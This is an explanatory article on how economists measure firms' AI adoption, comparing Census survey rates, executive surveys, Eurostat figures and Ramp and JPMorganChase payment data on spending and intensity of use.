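# Measuring how firms adopt AI: breadth, intensity and what counts as adopting it well

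## What it means for a firm to adopt AI

A firm adopts artificial intelligence (AI) when it begins to use the technology in its work. It may buy chatbot subscriptions for its office staff, switch on a forecasting feature in its accounting software, or train its own model. Governments and economists track adoption because the effects of AI on output, wages and jobs depend largely on what businesses do with it. They usually measure it by the share of firms that use AI at all. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) quotes the US Census Bureau's figure for late April 2026: 19.8% of firms had used AI in some business function during the previous two weeks. On this definition, a bakery whose owner drafted one advertisement with a chatbot in that fortnight and a bank that runs every loan application through a model both count as adopters.

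Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that studies often treat adopting AI, using it, investing in it and innovating with it as interchangeable, and rarely state which of these their data measure. The definition affects the measured adoption rate. In one set of US results that the paper cites, 7% of firms say they use AI to produce goods or services, and 17% say they use it in any business function.

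### Breadth, intensity, scope and integration

Adoption breadth, which economists also call the extensive margin, is the share of firms in a group, such as an industry or a country, that use AI at all. Adoption intensity, or the intensive margin, is how much AI an adopting firm uses or buys, usually per employee. It can be measured in messages sent, hours of use, dollars spent, or tokens, which are the pieces of text (often parts of words) that AI models read and write and that providers charge for.

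Functional scope is the number of business functions, such as sales or IT, in which one firm uses AI. The Census Bureau began asking about 15 of them in November 2025, according to Grundy and Breaux (2026), in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. The answers suggest that scope is usually narrow. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 57% of adopting firms use AI in only one to three functions, with sales and marketing the most common. (They call this "functional breadth", which is easy to confuse with breadth across firms.)

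Integration is how far a firm has built AI into its processes, rather than leaving it as a tool that individuals open when they choose. A consultant who polishes an email in a chat window is using AI with almost no integration. Castellacci retells a World Economic Forum case in which similar technology was integrated much further. In 2025 the consultancy KPMG took an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone, and connected it to KPMG's own record of past software migrations, about two hundred thousand pages of internal documentation. KPMG trained no new model. Most of the work was deciding which of three million documents to give the assistant. Coding errors reportedly fell by half, and consultants reported saving around ninety minutes a day. These gains deserve some caution, because this is a company's success story with no comparison group.

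Integration can also differ from intensity of use. A system that matches invoices to orders overnight may be deeply integrated into a firm's processes even if no employee ever sends it a message.

### The firm, the function and the worker

Statisticians can measure AI adoption by firm, by business function or by individual worker, and the results differ greatly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) in their jobs, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI of some kind.

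Much of the gap between 18% and 78% probably comes from firm size. The 78% figure is an employment-weighted rate, in which each firm counts in proportion to its number of employees. In an economy with nine firms of 10 people and one firm of 910, where only the big firm uses AI, the adoption rate would be 10% of firms but 91% when weighted by employment. US employment is also concentrated in large firms. In Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms and 56.2% of employment, and they adopt AI more than small firms do. Question wording and the choice of respondent may account for some of the rest.

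Firms and workers can also give different answers about AI use. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while in 23% of firms workers used it for work tasks. In some firms, workers use AI without any formal adoption, while other firms have adopted AI although no worker uses it in a task. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes employer-led from employee-initiated adoption in Germany. In its survey of nearly 10,000 employees, 64% used AI tools but only 20% used them frequently. A worker survey can detect a private chatbot account unknown to management, but it will tend to miss software that runs in the background, which a firm survey is more likely to detect.

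Castellacci would observe each AI application separately, a finer approach than any of these. One firm may have bought one system and built another, so asking whether the firm as a whole "buys" or "builds" makes little sense. This seems right in principle, but data on firms are a problem, since two of the three inventories that Castellacci uses to illustrate the idea cover government bodies.

### Total use as a product of three terms

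These concepts fit together in a piece of arithmetic. For a whole economy or industry, AI use per employee equals:

(employees in adopting firms ÷ all employees) × (AI users ÷ employees in adopting firms) × (total use ÷ AI users)

The equation holds by construction because the middle quantities cancel, provided that all AI use takes place in adopting firms. The first term is the employment-weighted adoption rate, the second is the share of staff in adopting firms who use AI, and the third is how much each user uses it. The equation leaves out AI use by an employee with a private chatbot account at a firm that answers "no", unless the statistician counts that firm as an adopter too.

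According to Allen's figures, about 54% of the labour force worked at firms that used large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and about 41% of workers used generative AI at work. Dividing the second figure by the first gives roughly 0.76 for the middle term. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different surveys with different respondents, and some of the 41% may work at firms that have not adopted AI. For the third term, only 12% of workers used generative AI daily, less than a third of those who used it at all.

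Usage records kept by AI providers can measure the last two terms more directly. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the workplace product of the AI company OpenAI. Their measures include weekly active users per employee and messages per active user, and they warn that no single measure captures the whole intensive margin. Between June 2025 and March 2026, output tokens grew about sevenfold across all ChatGPT Enterprise customers and nearly fourfold among firms that had adopted by June 2025. If total use in June 2025 is 100, it rose by about 600, and roughly 300 of that came from existing customers, whose growth does not change the adoption rate.

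Two hypothetical firms have 100 employees each. At firm A, 90 people each send 10 messages a week to an AI system. At firm B, 10 people each send 90.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the firm use AI? | Yes | Yes |
| Messages per employee per week | 9 | 9 |
| Share of employees who use AI | 90% | 10% |
| Messages per user per week | 10 | 90 |

The two firms look identical in a yes-or-no survey and in a measure of messages per employee. But nearly everyone at firm A uses AI about twice a working day, while at firm B ten people use it heavily and the other ninety work as they did before. Suppose each message saves two minutes. Both firms save 30 hours a week in total, which is 20 minutes per user at firm A and three hours per user at firm B. A firm could probably reassign three hours of one person's week more easily than 20 minutes from each of ninety people's weeks. But firm B would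 lose almost all of its AI use if those ten people left.

Even the full table doesn't show which employees use AI or how the firm has organized that use. The ten heavy users at firm B might all be programmers, or they might work in ten different departments. In either case, they might be following a process that the firm designed or using a chatbot on their own initiative.

### Diesel locomotives and machine tools

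Long before AI, economists distinguished a technology's spread across firms from its spread within them. In 1963 Edwin Mansfield published a study of how quickly American railroads replaced steam locomotives with diesels once they had begun, which he summarises in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* (1965). For thirty randomly chosen major railroads, he measured how long diesels took to go from 10% to 90% of a railroad's locomotives. The average was nine years, but six railroads took only three or four, and three took fourteen or more. Counting the railroads that had diesels would not have shown these differences.

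Mansfield's model explained about 70% of the variation. Railroads converted faster when diesels were more profitable for them and when they had more liquid assets to pay for the change. Late starters also converted faster, perhaps because they had learned from others' experience. In Mansfield's data on fourteen innovations in four industries, larger firms tended to begin using a new technique sooner, but once they had started, larger railroads took longer to convert to diesel. Chatterji and colleagues similarly find that larger public companies today are more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but that the larger buyers use it less per employee.

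The railroad measure counted the locomotives a railroad owned, which may differ from how much it ran them, just as a count of software licences may differ from how much a firm uses the software. When Mansfield used data on freight service instead, the differences among firms shrank but remained considerable.

Later work found that the gap between the two margins can last for years. *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology* (Battisti and Stoneman, 2003) studied computer-controlled machine tools in British engineering. Many years after the tools were first used, the industry could still make only a small part of its output on them, even though most firms had them. *E-Business Usage Across and Within Firms in the UK* (Battisti, Canepa and Stoneman) looked at the internet in 2000. About 83% of the firms in the sample used it for business, but only 26% used it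 to take orders or trade with other businesses. The other users had a basic web presence or looked things up.

### General-purpose technologies

AI has more possible uses than a machine tool, and many economists think it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity and the computer. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives three tests for such a technology: it spreads widely, prompts many further innovations among its users, and keeps improving.

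They contrast the light bulb with the electric dynamo. Better lighting made workers more productive, but once every workplace had it, output per hour stayed higher and its growth returned to the old rate. For instance, an invention that makes everyone 5% more productive and takes ten years to spread adds about half a percentage point a year to growth for a decade, and nothing after that. With the dynamo, factories could use electric motors instead of driving their machines through belts connected to a central source of power. This saved energy and also let them arrange production differently, which brought further gains.

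Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI passes all three tests, although they describe the quantitative evidence on productivity as "green shoots" and expect AI to take time to spread through the economy. If AI does resemble the dynamo, the date a firm buys it is a poor predictor of how much the firm benefits. Much would depend on complementary investment, meaning the money and time the firm spends on training, data, software and new ways of working.

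### What productivity measures

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. It can rise because people work in better ways or because they have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the measured amounts of labour and capital do not explain, is meant to separate these two causes. In the standard calculation, TFP growth equals output growth, minus capital growth times capital's share of income, minus labour growth times labour's share. If a firm's output grows by 5% while its workforce stays the same and its capital grows by 10%, its labour productivity rises by 5%. With a capital share of 0.3, the extra capital accounts for 3 percentage points of that rise, and TFP growth accounts for the other 2. Mansfield drew the same distinction for the railroads, where output per man-hour rose partly because of diesels and other new techniques and partly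 because there was more capital per hour of labour.

Company accounts rarely contain the data needed for either measure, so studies of individual firms often use revenue per employee instead, as Yu and colleagues do. This figure is easy to obtain but easily misread. A firm with 100 employees and $20 million in revenue earns $200,000 per employee. If it outsources 20 jobs and sells as much as before, the figure rises to $250,000, though nobody is producing more. A price increase can have the same effect.

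Different measures of adoption can rank the same firms differently, so researchers have to choose which one to use. They also have to work out whether using more AI makes a firm more productive, or whether productive firms just happen to use more of it. The hardest problem is probably defining what it means to adopt AI well. Firms A and B send the same number of messages, and economists have no agreed standard for judging which one adopts AI better.

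## Counting adopters: the case for breadth

A survey that asks only whether a firm uses AI cannot distinguish firm A from firm B. The best argument for asking anyway, as statistical agencies do, is that the survey also counts firms that don't use AI. An AI provider's usage records cover only its own customers, whereas a random sample of businesses includes roofers, dentists and freight brokers who have never opened a chatbot. Without data on such firms, nobody can work out what share of firms use AI or which kinds of firm do not yet use it.

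The question is also easy to answer. The owner of a small firm probably knows whether anyone there used AI in the past two weeks, but almost certainly doesn't know how many tokens they used. An agency can therefore ask very different firms the same question every few weeks.

Some evidence suggests that the answers track real use. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) compared a survey of Danish firms with a separate survey of workers and found similar results. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that countries and industries where more workers use AI also have more firms that report using it. American firms have also predicted their own use quite well recently. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% later said they were, according to TechInformed.

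### The Census Bureau's survey

The main American source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers non-farm businesses that have employees. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the bureau splits a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels of roughly 200,000. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm gets the form every 12 weeks for a year. The form takes about nine minutes to complete.

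From November 2025 to October 2026, the AI question was whether a business had used "Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions" in "the last two weeks". It gave examples including machine learning and voice recognition, and firms could answer yes, no or "do not know". Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tabulation of the Census releases, shows that the rate rose from 17.3% in the two weeks to November 16, 2025, to 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. It was 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1, 2026, on a slightly different question.

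*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a response rate of around 10%, or about 117,000 businesses, for the rounds between November 2025 and February 2026. That still gives roughly 20,000 replies a round. If they came from a simple random sample, an estimate of 18% would have a margin of error of only about half a percentage point.

The bigger risk is that the firms that reply differ from those that don't. Suppose that 250 of every 1,000 firms use AI, and that 12% of users reply but only 8% of non-users do. The bureau would then receive 30 replies from users and 60 from non-users, and would measure an adoption rate of 33% when the true rate is 25%. Reweighting can correct for known characteristics. Pulito and colleagues had government registers covering every Danish firm, which showed that their respondents averaged 90 employees, compared with 36 across all firms. Reweighting brought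 the respondents' average down to 38. But no register records how interested a firm is in AI, which may well affect whether its manager answers questions about it.

Because the panels rotate, successive readings also come from different firms. In health care and social assistance, the rate went from 21.6% to 18.6% and back to 21.8% over three consecutive rounds in early 2026. The dip probably reflects the change in firms surveyed, rather than health care providers giving up AI for two weeks. For a single industry, an average over six rounds, which covers every panel, is much safer than any one reading.

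### Two changes of wording

Until November 2025, the bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". A respondent who read this strictly would have answered no if the firm used AI only to write advertisements or sort invoices. According to Allen, the bureau chose this cautious wording in 2023 to capture significant use. When it changed the wording to "any of its business functions", the adoption rate jumped.

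Measured adoption jumped by about seven percentage points when the wording changed. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), a shorter account by Bick and the same co-authors, gives about 10% just before the change and 17% just after. Allen's figures imply a similar starting point, since a rise of 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025 puts the rate at about 9.6% by then. Accounts of the jump differ mainly because they start from different dates. Some compare 17% with the 7% recorded in early 2025, which makes the new wording appear to have more than doubled the rate. At that year's pace, two months of ordinary growth would add less than one point, so the wording probably explains nearly all of the seven-point jump.

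The effect varied by industry. In Allen's figures, the rate rose by 159% in manufacturing (7.5 points) and by 47% in professional services (10.6 points). A manufacturer that used AI only for marketing would have had to answer no to the old question, while a law firm could regard most of its work as producing a service and so answer yes. The wording also affected comparisons by firm size. Under the old question, adoption was highest among the largest firms and those with one to four employees, but under the new one, the smallest firms were clearly behind the large ones.

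The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" in late September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The question now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this is what people used to call AI, and has a new list of examples that includes marketing, coding and pricing. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the text.

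The rate barely moved, from 24.6% in the last round with the old name to 24.2% and then 25.0%. "Do not know" answers rose from 10–11% of replies at the end of 2025 to the 13.9% that IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported for early December 2026, though nobody has shown that the new name is the cause. An unfamiliar name and a more helpful list of examples could also push the answers in opposite directions, so a steady rate doesn't prove that the rewording had no effect.

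### Five sources, seven rates

Other estimates from about the same time differ widely. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI, though nine in ten of the executives had seen no effect on productivity so far. The NBER's summary of the study, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), gives 78% for the US and 59% for Australia. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found 20% in 2025. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the American firms in data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for AI in September 2026.

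| Source and date | Rate | Whom it covers | What counts as a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | 18% | Employer firms, each counted once | AI in any business function in the last two weeks |
| Same survey, employment-weighted | 32% | The same firms, counted by employees | The same |
| Executive survey, winter 2025–26, US | 78% | Firms, counted by employees | An executive reports at least one listed AI technology |
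| Same survey, four countries | 69% | The same | The same |
| US worker survey, November 2025 | 41% | Individual workers | Uses generative AI for the job |
| Eurostat, early 2025 | 20% | EU firms with 10 or more employees | Uses at least one of eight listed AI technologies |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 56% | US firms in Ramp's payment data | Paid for an AI product that month |

The step from 18% to 32% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* is the easiest to explain, because the firms and their answers are the same and only the weights differ. The table below approximates the calculation with more recent figures. The shares of firms and employment come from Allen, and the adoption rates are averages over the six rounds to early October 2026, as charted by Willison. The 22.6% rate is the simple average of Willison's four groups of firms with fewer than 50 employees.

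| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

To count every firm once, multiply each adoption rate by the share of firms and add up the results:

21.5 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 23.1%

This is close to the 23.3% that the published national readings average over the same six rounds. To count by employees, use the share of employment instead:

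6.0 + 2.1 + 3.2 + 22.9 = 34.2%

The largest firms contribute less than half a point to the first total and almost 23 points to the second. The true weighted rate is probably higher than 34%, because this calculation treats a firm of 300 people and a firm of 100,000 alike.

### Why executives report so much more

Firm size also explains part of the executives' 78%, but not all of it. If every firm with 250 or more employees had answered yes to the Census Bureau, and smaller firms had answered as they actually did, the weighted rate in the example would be 68%, still ten points below the executives' figure.

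The size mix of the executive survey's sample doesn't fully explain the gap either. In its unweighted American sample, the adoption rate is 69%, and 27% of firms have 250 or more employees. Applying the Census adoption rates to the same mix of sizes gives only about 30%. Firms of similar size seem to have given very different answers to the two surveys.

Part of the reason may be that the executive survey names seven types of AI technology, and a list can remind people of things they wouldn't otherwise have thought of as AI, such as the machine learning in a fraud filter. The Census Bureau also found a higher rate when it asked about a list of technologies in the winter of 2023–24 than when it asked its standard question.

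The respondents differ too. Yotzov and colleagues suspect that whoever fills in the Census form knows less about AI use across the firm than a senior executive does. But even if every "do not know" at the end of 2025 had come from a firm that used AI, the Census rate would have been at most about 29%. Some people who answered no may also have been wrong, and it's hard to say how many.

German data can be used to check both explanations, because Eurostat's survey also lists technologies and is addressed to the person in charge of IT. Bick and colleagues report that 26% of German firms used AI in that survey, compared with 65% in the executive survey. Employment weighting and most of a year's growth account for some of the difference. Bick and colleagues suggest two further causes. Large firms appear to be over-represented in the executive survey, at least in the US. Executives also answer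 a question about their personal use of AI before answering one about the firm, so some may count their own chatbot use as the company's. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to say they use AI. Nobody has yet measured how much each of these matters, although rerunning the survey without the personal question would be a simple start.

### Europe, workers and payments

The headline rates of AI use in early 2025, 20% of firms in the European Union and 7% in the United States, are not comparable because the surveys asked different questions. Eurostat asks whether a firm uses AI for any purpose, and then which business functions it serves. The only question both surveys shared was whether the firm used AI for production, and on that measure the US was ahead by 7% to 4%.

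Eurostat's survey is much slower than the American one, but it covers many countries, and national agencies surveyed 157,000 firms for it in 2025. The EU adoption rate was 8% in 2021 and about the same in 2023, then rose to 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Eurostat added image, video and audio generation to its list in 2025, which may account for a little of that year's increase. Denmark had the highest rate, at 42%, while Poland, Greece and Romania were below 10%.

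Across Europe, five times as many firms used AI for any purpose as used it for production. Bick and colleagues applied the European pattern to the American production figure and projected that 34% of US firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025. When the Census Bureau asked about any business function that November, it found half that share. Leaving out firms with fewer than 10 employees, as Eurostat does, hardly changes this. Bick and colleagues conclude that the newer Census question still misses a good deal of AI use, because it doesn't list technologies and firms may take "the last two weeks" literally.

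The projection could also be too high. Eurostat's examples of AI in production are mostly industrial, such as predictive maintenance and surveillance drones. An American accountant who used AI to draft a client's report could reasonably have said it helped in "producing services". If many firms read the old American question that broadly, the European ratio would overstate how many AI users the question missed.

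Worker surveys support the view that the Census rate is too low. The share of workers who used AI was 41%, while the employment-weighted share of firms that used it was 32%. The worker share should be the smaller of the two, because some people in an adopting firm don't use AI themselves. Bick and colleagues found that 43% of US workers used AI in early 2026, compared with 32% across six European countries.

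The worker question has no time limit, and the worker survey includes government employees, whom the Census survey leaves out. But even in the previous week, 35% of workers had used generative AI, and that excludes other kinds of AI. A fair number of people must be using AI in firms that didn't answer yes, unless the worker survey, which recruits its respondents online, attracts too many AI users.

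Ramp's 56% is more than double the Census readings for September 2026, which were about 24%. Payment records miss free tools, which should lower Ramp's rate, but they also include unused subscriptions, and a month gives a firm more chances to count than the Census's two weeks. The main difference is probably the sample, because firms that run their spending through Ramp are not typical of American business. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the same series as showing that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI, but a sample of one company's customers can't support a claim that broad.

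Allen recommends the Census figure for the share of American businesses that use AI, and treats the 78% as an upper bound on the share of workers who have access to AI at work. That seems reasonable, as long as readers don't take the Census level too literally. Comparisons within a single survey are more reliable than the levels. For example, the share of firms using AI for production and the share using it for anything have a correlation of 0.86 across European countries, so countries rank in much the same order on the narrow and broad questions.

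### When most large firms say yes

Some economists would say that the adoption rate is becoming less useful as a measure. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 50–60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance were already using AI in the winter of 2025–26. The executives in the four-country survey expect adoption to rise only from 69% to about 75% over three years. Even if their firms' use of AI grew tenfold in that time, the adoption rate would rise by only about six points.

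A yes from a large firm also carries little information. Imagine that every employee in the country has a 1% chance of using AI in a given fortnight, independently of everyone else. The chance that a firm has at least one user is then:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of employees. For a firm of 10 this comes to about 10%, and for a firm of 250 it is 92%. The large firm looks like a leader although its staff are no keener on AI than anyone else. Real respondents don't answer yes for every stray user, or the Census rates for large firms would be far higher than they are. But the bias runs in this direction.

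Most firms still say they don't use AI, and on Census figures adoption is far from universal even among large firms. Among those with 250 or more employees, 40.7% reported using AI in the six survey rounds to early October 2026, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four employees and 21.1% of those with five to nine. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms and provide more than a quarter of the jobs.

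A yes-or-no measure of AI use works better for these small firms than for a bank, because one user in a company of three is a third of the staff. The adoption rate can also show a standstill that sales data might hide if existing small customers are buying more. Grundy and Breaux found that between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones.

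The objection still holds for the largest firms, which employ over half of American workers. A bank that reported using AI in 2024 will keep reporting it even if its staff's use doubles or halves.

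## Measuring what firms spend on AI

A bank whose staff double their use of AI will probably pay more for it. Companies that process business payments can see this spending, and some now publish statistics on it.

Economists who use payments data like that nobody has to interpret a question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes a Census Bureau document about people who answered no to the old question on AI, then mentioned in interviews that they used it in hiring or accounting. If their firms had paid for those tools, a payments measure would have counted the firms, however the respondents interpreted the question's phrase "goods or services".

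Payment records also show amounts and dates, so a $25 subscription is easy to tell from a $25,000 monthly bill. A payments company sees the same customers every month, so it can follow a firm from its first purchase onwards, whereas the Census Bureau's rotating panels can follow a firm for only a year. Surveys can ask about amounts too, as the Atlanta Fed (2026) did with executives in March 2026, but then someone at each firm has to work out the total.

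### How Ramp builds its index

The Ramp AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses that pay their suppliers through Ramp. Ramp (2026) builds it in roughly these steps:

1. A customer pays a supplier by company card, invoice or bank transfer, and uploads the receipt or bill.
2. Ramp's software extracts the text of each line on the document.
3. Ramp uses the supplier's name and the line items to decide whether the payment was for AI. The line items matter when one supplier sells several things, such as a cloud company that rents out both file storage and AI models.
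4. Any firm with at least one AI payment in a month counts as an adopter for that month.
5. Ramp adds up each firm's AI payments for the month and divides them by its number of employees.

Ramp publishes median AI spending per employee among firms that pay for AI, and within the top 10% and top 1% of those firms. According to TechInformed (2026), this spending includes subscriptions to language models and to coding agents, which are programs that write software with limited supervision. It also includes rented AI processors and the tokens a firm buys for its own software to use through an API, a direct connection to a provider's model.

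Receipts avoid the problem of badly worded survey questions, but someone still has to decide which spending counts as AI. Kharazian (2025) explains in *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* that Ramp updated its classification model that summer to catch more API spending and new kinds of subscription. The update made a measured decline in adoption smaller.

Until June 2026 the index mainly tracked the adoption rate. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* then announced a shift to spending per employee, on the grounds that the share of businesses using AI "is rapidly approaching 100%". That phrase overstates how fast adoption is growing. The adoption rate in Ramp's index was 55.9% in September 2026, up 12.1 points in a year. At that pace it would take more than three and a half years to reach 100%.

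### From $16 to $10,000 per employee

The firms that spend the most on AI spend far more than ordinary firms. The table shows Ramp's published figures for monthly AI spending per employee among firms that pay for AI.

| Release or month in 2026 | Median firm | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release, June | $11.38 | $611 | $7,449 |
| July | $11.95 | $650 | $7,400 |
| August | $14.74 | $740 | $8,568 |
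| September | $15.70 | $813 | $9,568 |
| October | $16.32 | $801 | $10,200 |

The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that spending per employee fell in all three groups in November, perhaps partly because of the Thanksgiving holiday.

A firm of 100 people at the October median spends about $1,630 a month, enough to buy most of its staff a $20 subscription. A firm of the same size in the middle of the top 1% spends about $1 million. An average doesn't show this gap. If one firm in a group of 100 equal-sized firms spends $10,000 per employee a month, nine spend $800 and ninety spend $16, the average is $186, though no firm spends close to that.

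The table also leaves out the 44% of Ramp's customers that paid nothing for AI in September. Including them as zeros would bring the median well below $16, because the median customer would then be among the lowest-spending of the firms that pay for AI.

Between the first release and October, the median rose by 43% and the top 1% figure by 37%, so the ratio between them hardly changed. In dollars, the median rose by about $5 per employee and the top 1% figure by about $2,750.

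Some of the month-to-month movement, though, comes from revisions to the data rather than changes in spending. The top 1% is probably fewer than 500 firms, so late transactions can change its figure a lot. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* raised the July figure for this group from about $7,400 to $7,976 and reported that spending then fell by 9.7% in August, to $7,205. Ramp's index page now gives $8,568 for August, which would mean spending rose that month, unless Ramp has also revised July again. The increase in the median from $11.95 in July to $14.74 in August may also be partly due to revisions.

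Ranking groups of firms by spending per employee can also reverse their order by adoption rate. In September, 65.7% of Ramp's large customers paid for AI, compared with 50.0% of its small ones. But according to TechInformed's account of Ramp's summer report, firms with fewer than 25 employees spent a median of $23 per employee a month, while firms with 100 or more spent $3.

Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* (2026) suggests that small firms use AI more intensely because they often have no engineering or finance team of their own. This may well be true, but part of the gap comes from dividing spending by the number of employees. A single $20 subscription comes to $10 per employee in a firm of two and four cents in a firm of 500, so a very small firm that pays for AI at all can hardly look like a light spender. Spending per employee therefore makes small firms look like stronger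 adopters, much as asking only whether a firm uses AI does for large firms.

### Token use and the working week

Heavy spending on AI could come from staff using it a lot or from agents running unsupervised day and night. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for the second by checking which days of the week businesses used tokens. Agents that never stop should use about a seventh of their tokens (14.3%) on Sundays. Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

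The figures put an upper limit on round-the-clock use. Suppose agents work evenly through the week and all other AI use stops on Sundays. Agents would then account for 6.3 ÷ 14.3, or 44%, of tokens. Since some people work on Sundays, the true share should be lower, which supports Stevens's "most".

But plenty of autonomous work would not be spread evenly. An agent that answers customers' emails or checks invoices runs mostly when those emails and invoices arrive, so its use would follow the working week even with no employee directing it. Sunday's share of token use can also fall while Sunday use grows. If total token use doubled over the period, for example, Sunday use would have risen by 29%.

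The token data come from customers that use a Ramp product for managing AI bills. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* describes this group as slightly more tech-focused than the main sample. Such firms probably run more autonomous agents than most, so their low Sunday share is more informative than it would be for less tech-focused firms.

### Sporadic and regular payers

Ramp's index shows how much firms spend, but a large bill could come from a one-off experiment. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) looks at whether firms keep paying. It tracks payments to more than 500 AI tools by 4.6 million small businesses that banked with Chase between 2019 and 2025.

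By the end of 2025, 17.7% of these businesses had paid for AI at least once. The close match with the Census Bureau's 17.8%, which JPMorganChase uses as a comparison, is probably a coincidence, because the Chase figure includes firms that have since stopped paying and businesses with no employees, which the Census survey leaves out. Among Chase customers with employees, the rate was 26.1%.

JPMorganChase calls a firm a consistent user in a given year if it paid for AI in at least half of the months observed, or if its AI spending that year was in the top tenth. All other paying firms are sporadic users. The ratio of consistent to sporadic users rose from about 1.2 in 2023 to about 1.7 in 2025, so the consistent share of paying firms rose from roughly 55% to 63%.

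This definition misclassifies some firms. A business that subscribes in September and pays every month until December looks sporadic that year, so a rush of new subscribers lowers the ratio even if nobody cancels. A firm that pays for a whole year at once may also look sporadic, while one very large purchase can make a firm "consistent". On a stricter test, 30.8% of firms that paid for generative AI in 2025 made at least 12 payments that year, up from 12.2% in 2023. Payments became more regular by both measures. This is weaker evidence that use became more regular, because a forgotten subscription also renews each month.

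The Chase data also show that an influx of new customers can lower median spending even when existing customers spend more. Among all small businesses paying for AI, the median fell from about $78 a month in 2022 to $28 in 2025. Yet it rose from about $50 to $90 for firms that started in 2019, and from about $20 to $29 for those that started in 2024. The overall median fell because so many new customers bought cheap subscriptions. The share of paying firms that spent $40 or less a month rose from 35% in 2022 to 63% in 2025. A researcher who saw only the overall median might have concluded that small businesses were losing interest in AI.

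### Ramp's customers are not typical firms

Ramp has never claimed that its customers are a random sample. When it launched the index, Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that firms which choose Ramp are more likely to adopt AI. It has since said that software startups make up less than 10% of its active customers, and that its largest customer groups also include health care, manufacturing and construction firms. But it accepts that its customers tend to be larger, faster-growing and keener on technology than most American businesses. It publishes results by size and industry so that researchers can apply their own weights.

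Reweighting doesn't solve the problem. Even among Ramp's small customers, half paid for AI in September 2026, so no mix of firm sizes can bring the rate below 50%. The lowest rate among the seven industries in the index was 33.0%, for accommodation and food, still well above the Census Bureau's national figure of about 24%. Ramp's customers must differ in other ways from firms of the same size and industry.

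The Chase data show a similar pattern. By December 2025, 8.9% of the small construction firms that banked with Chase had ever paid for AI. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of its construction customers paid for AI in March 2026 alone.

The Ramp and Chase data differ on amounts as well as rates. Kharazian finds that a typical Ramp customer's AI spending grows by an average of 23.6% a month in its first year, which would compound to nearly thirteen times the starting level. In the Chase data, median spending among small businesses that began paying in 2024 rose by less than half. The two measures are not quite comparable, because a few fast-growing firms can pull up an average but not a median. Still, the gap is so wide that it is risky to use the $16 median as a benchmark for a local business.

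Ramp prefers to see its customers as an early view of what other firms will do later. This is a forecast, and Ramp's own evidence for it is mixed. One risk Kharazian lists for the AI industry is that spending is failing to spread beyond technology, finance and technical services.

### AI that leaves no receipt

Ramp says actual adoption is likely higher than its index shows, because payments data miss free chatbots and employees' personal accounts. This is a good argument about Ramp's own customers, but they are such an unusual sample that it doesn't show the index is too low for American business as a whole.

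AI spending is harder to measure when the AI comes as part of other software. Ramp acknowledges that it probably undercounts firms that get Google's Gemini with their Workspace subscription, since the bill may have no separate line for AI. The St. Louis Fed attaches a similar warning to the Ramp adoption series in its public database. Ramp can track the payments when a software company charges separately for its AI features, but if the company raises the price of the whole package instead, a customer's AI spending appears to be zero, even though every employee may have an AI assistant.

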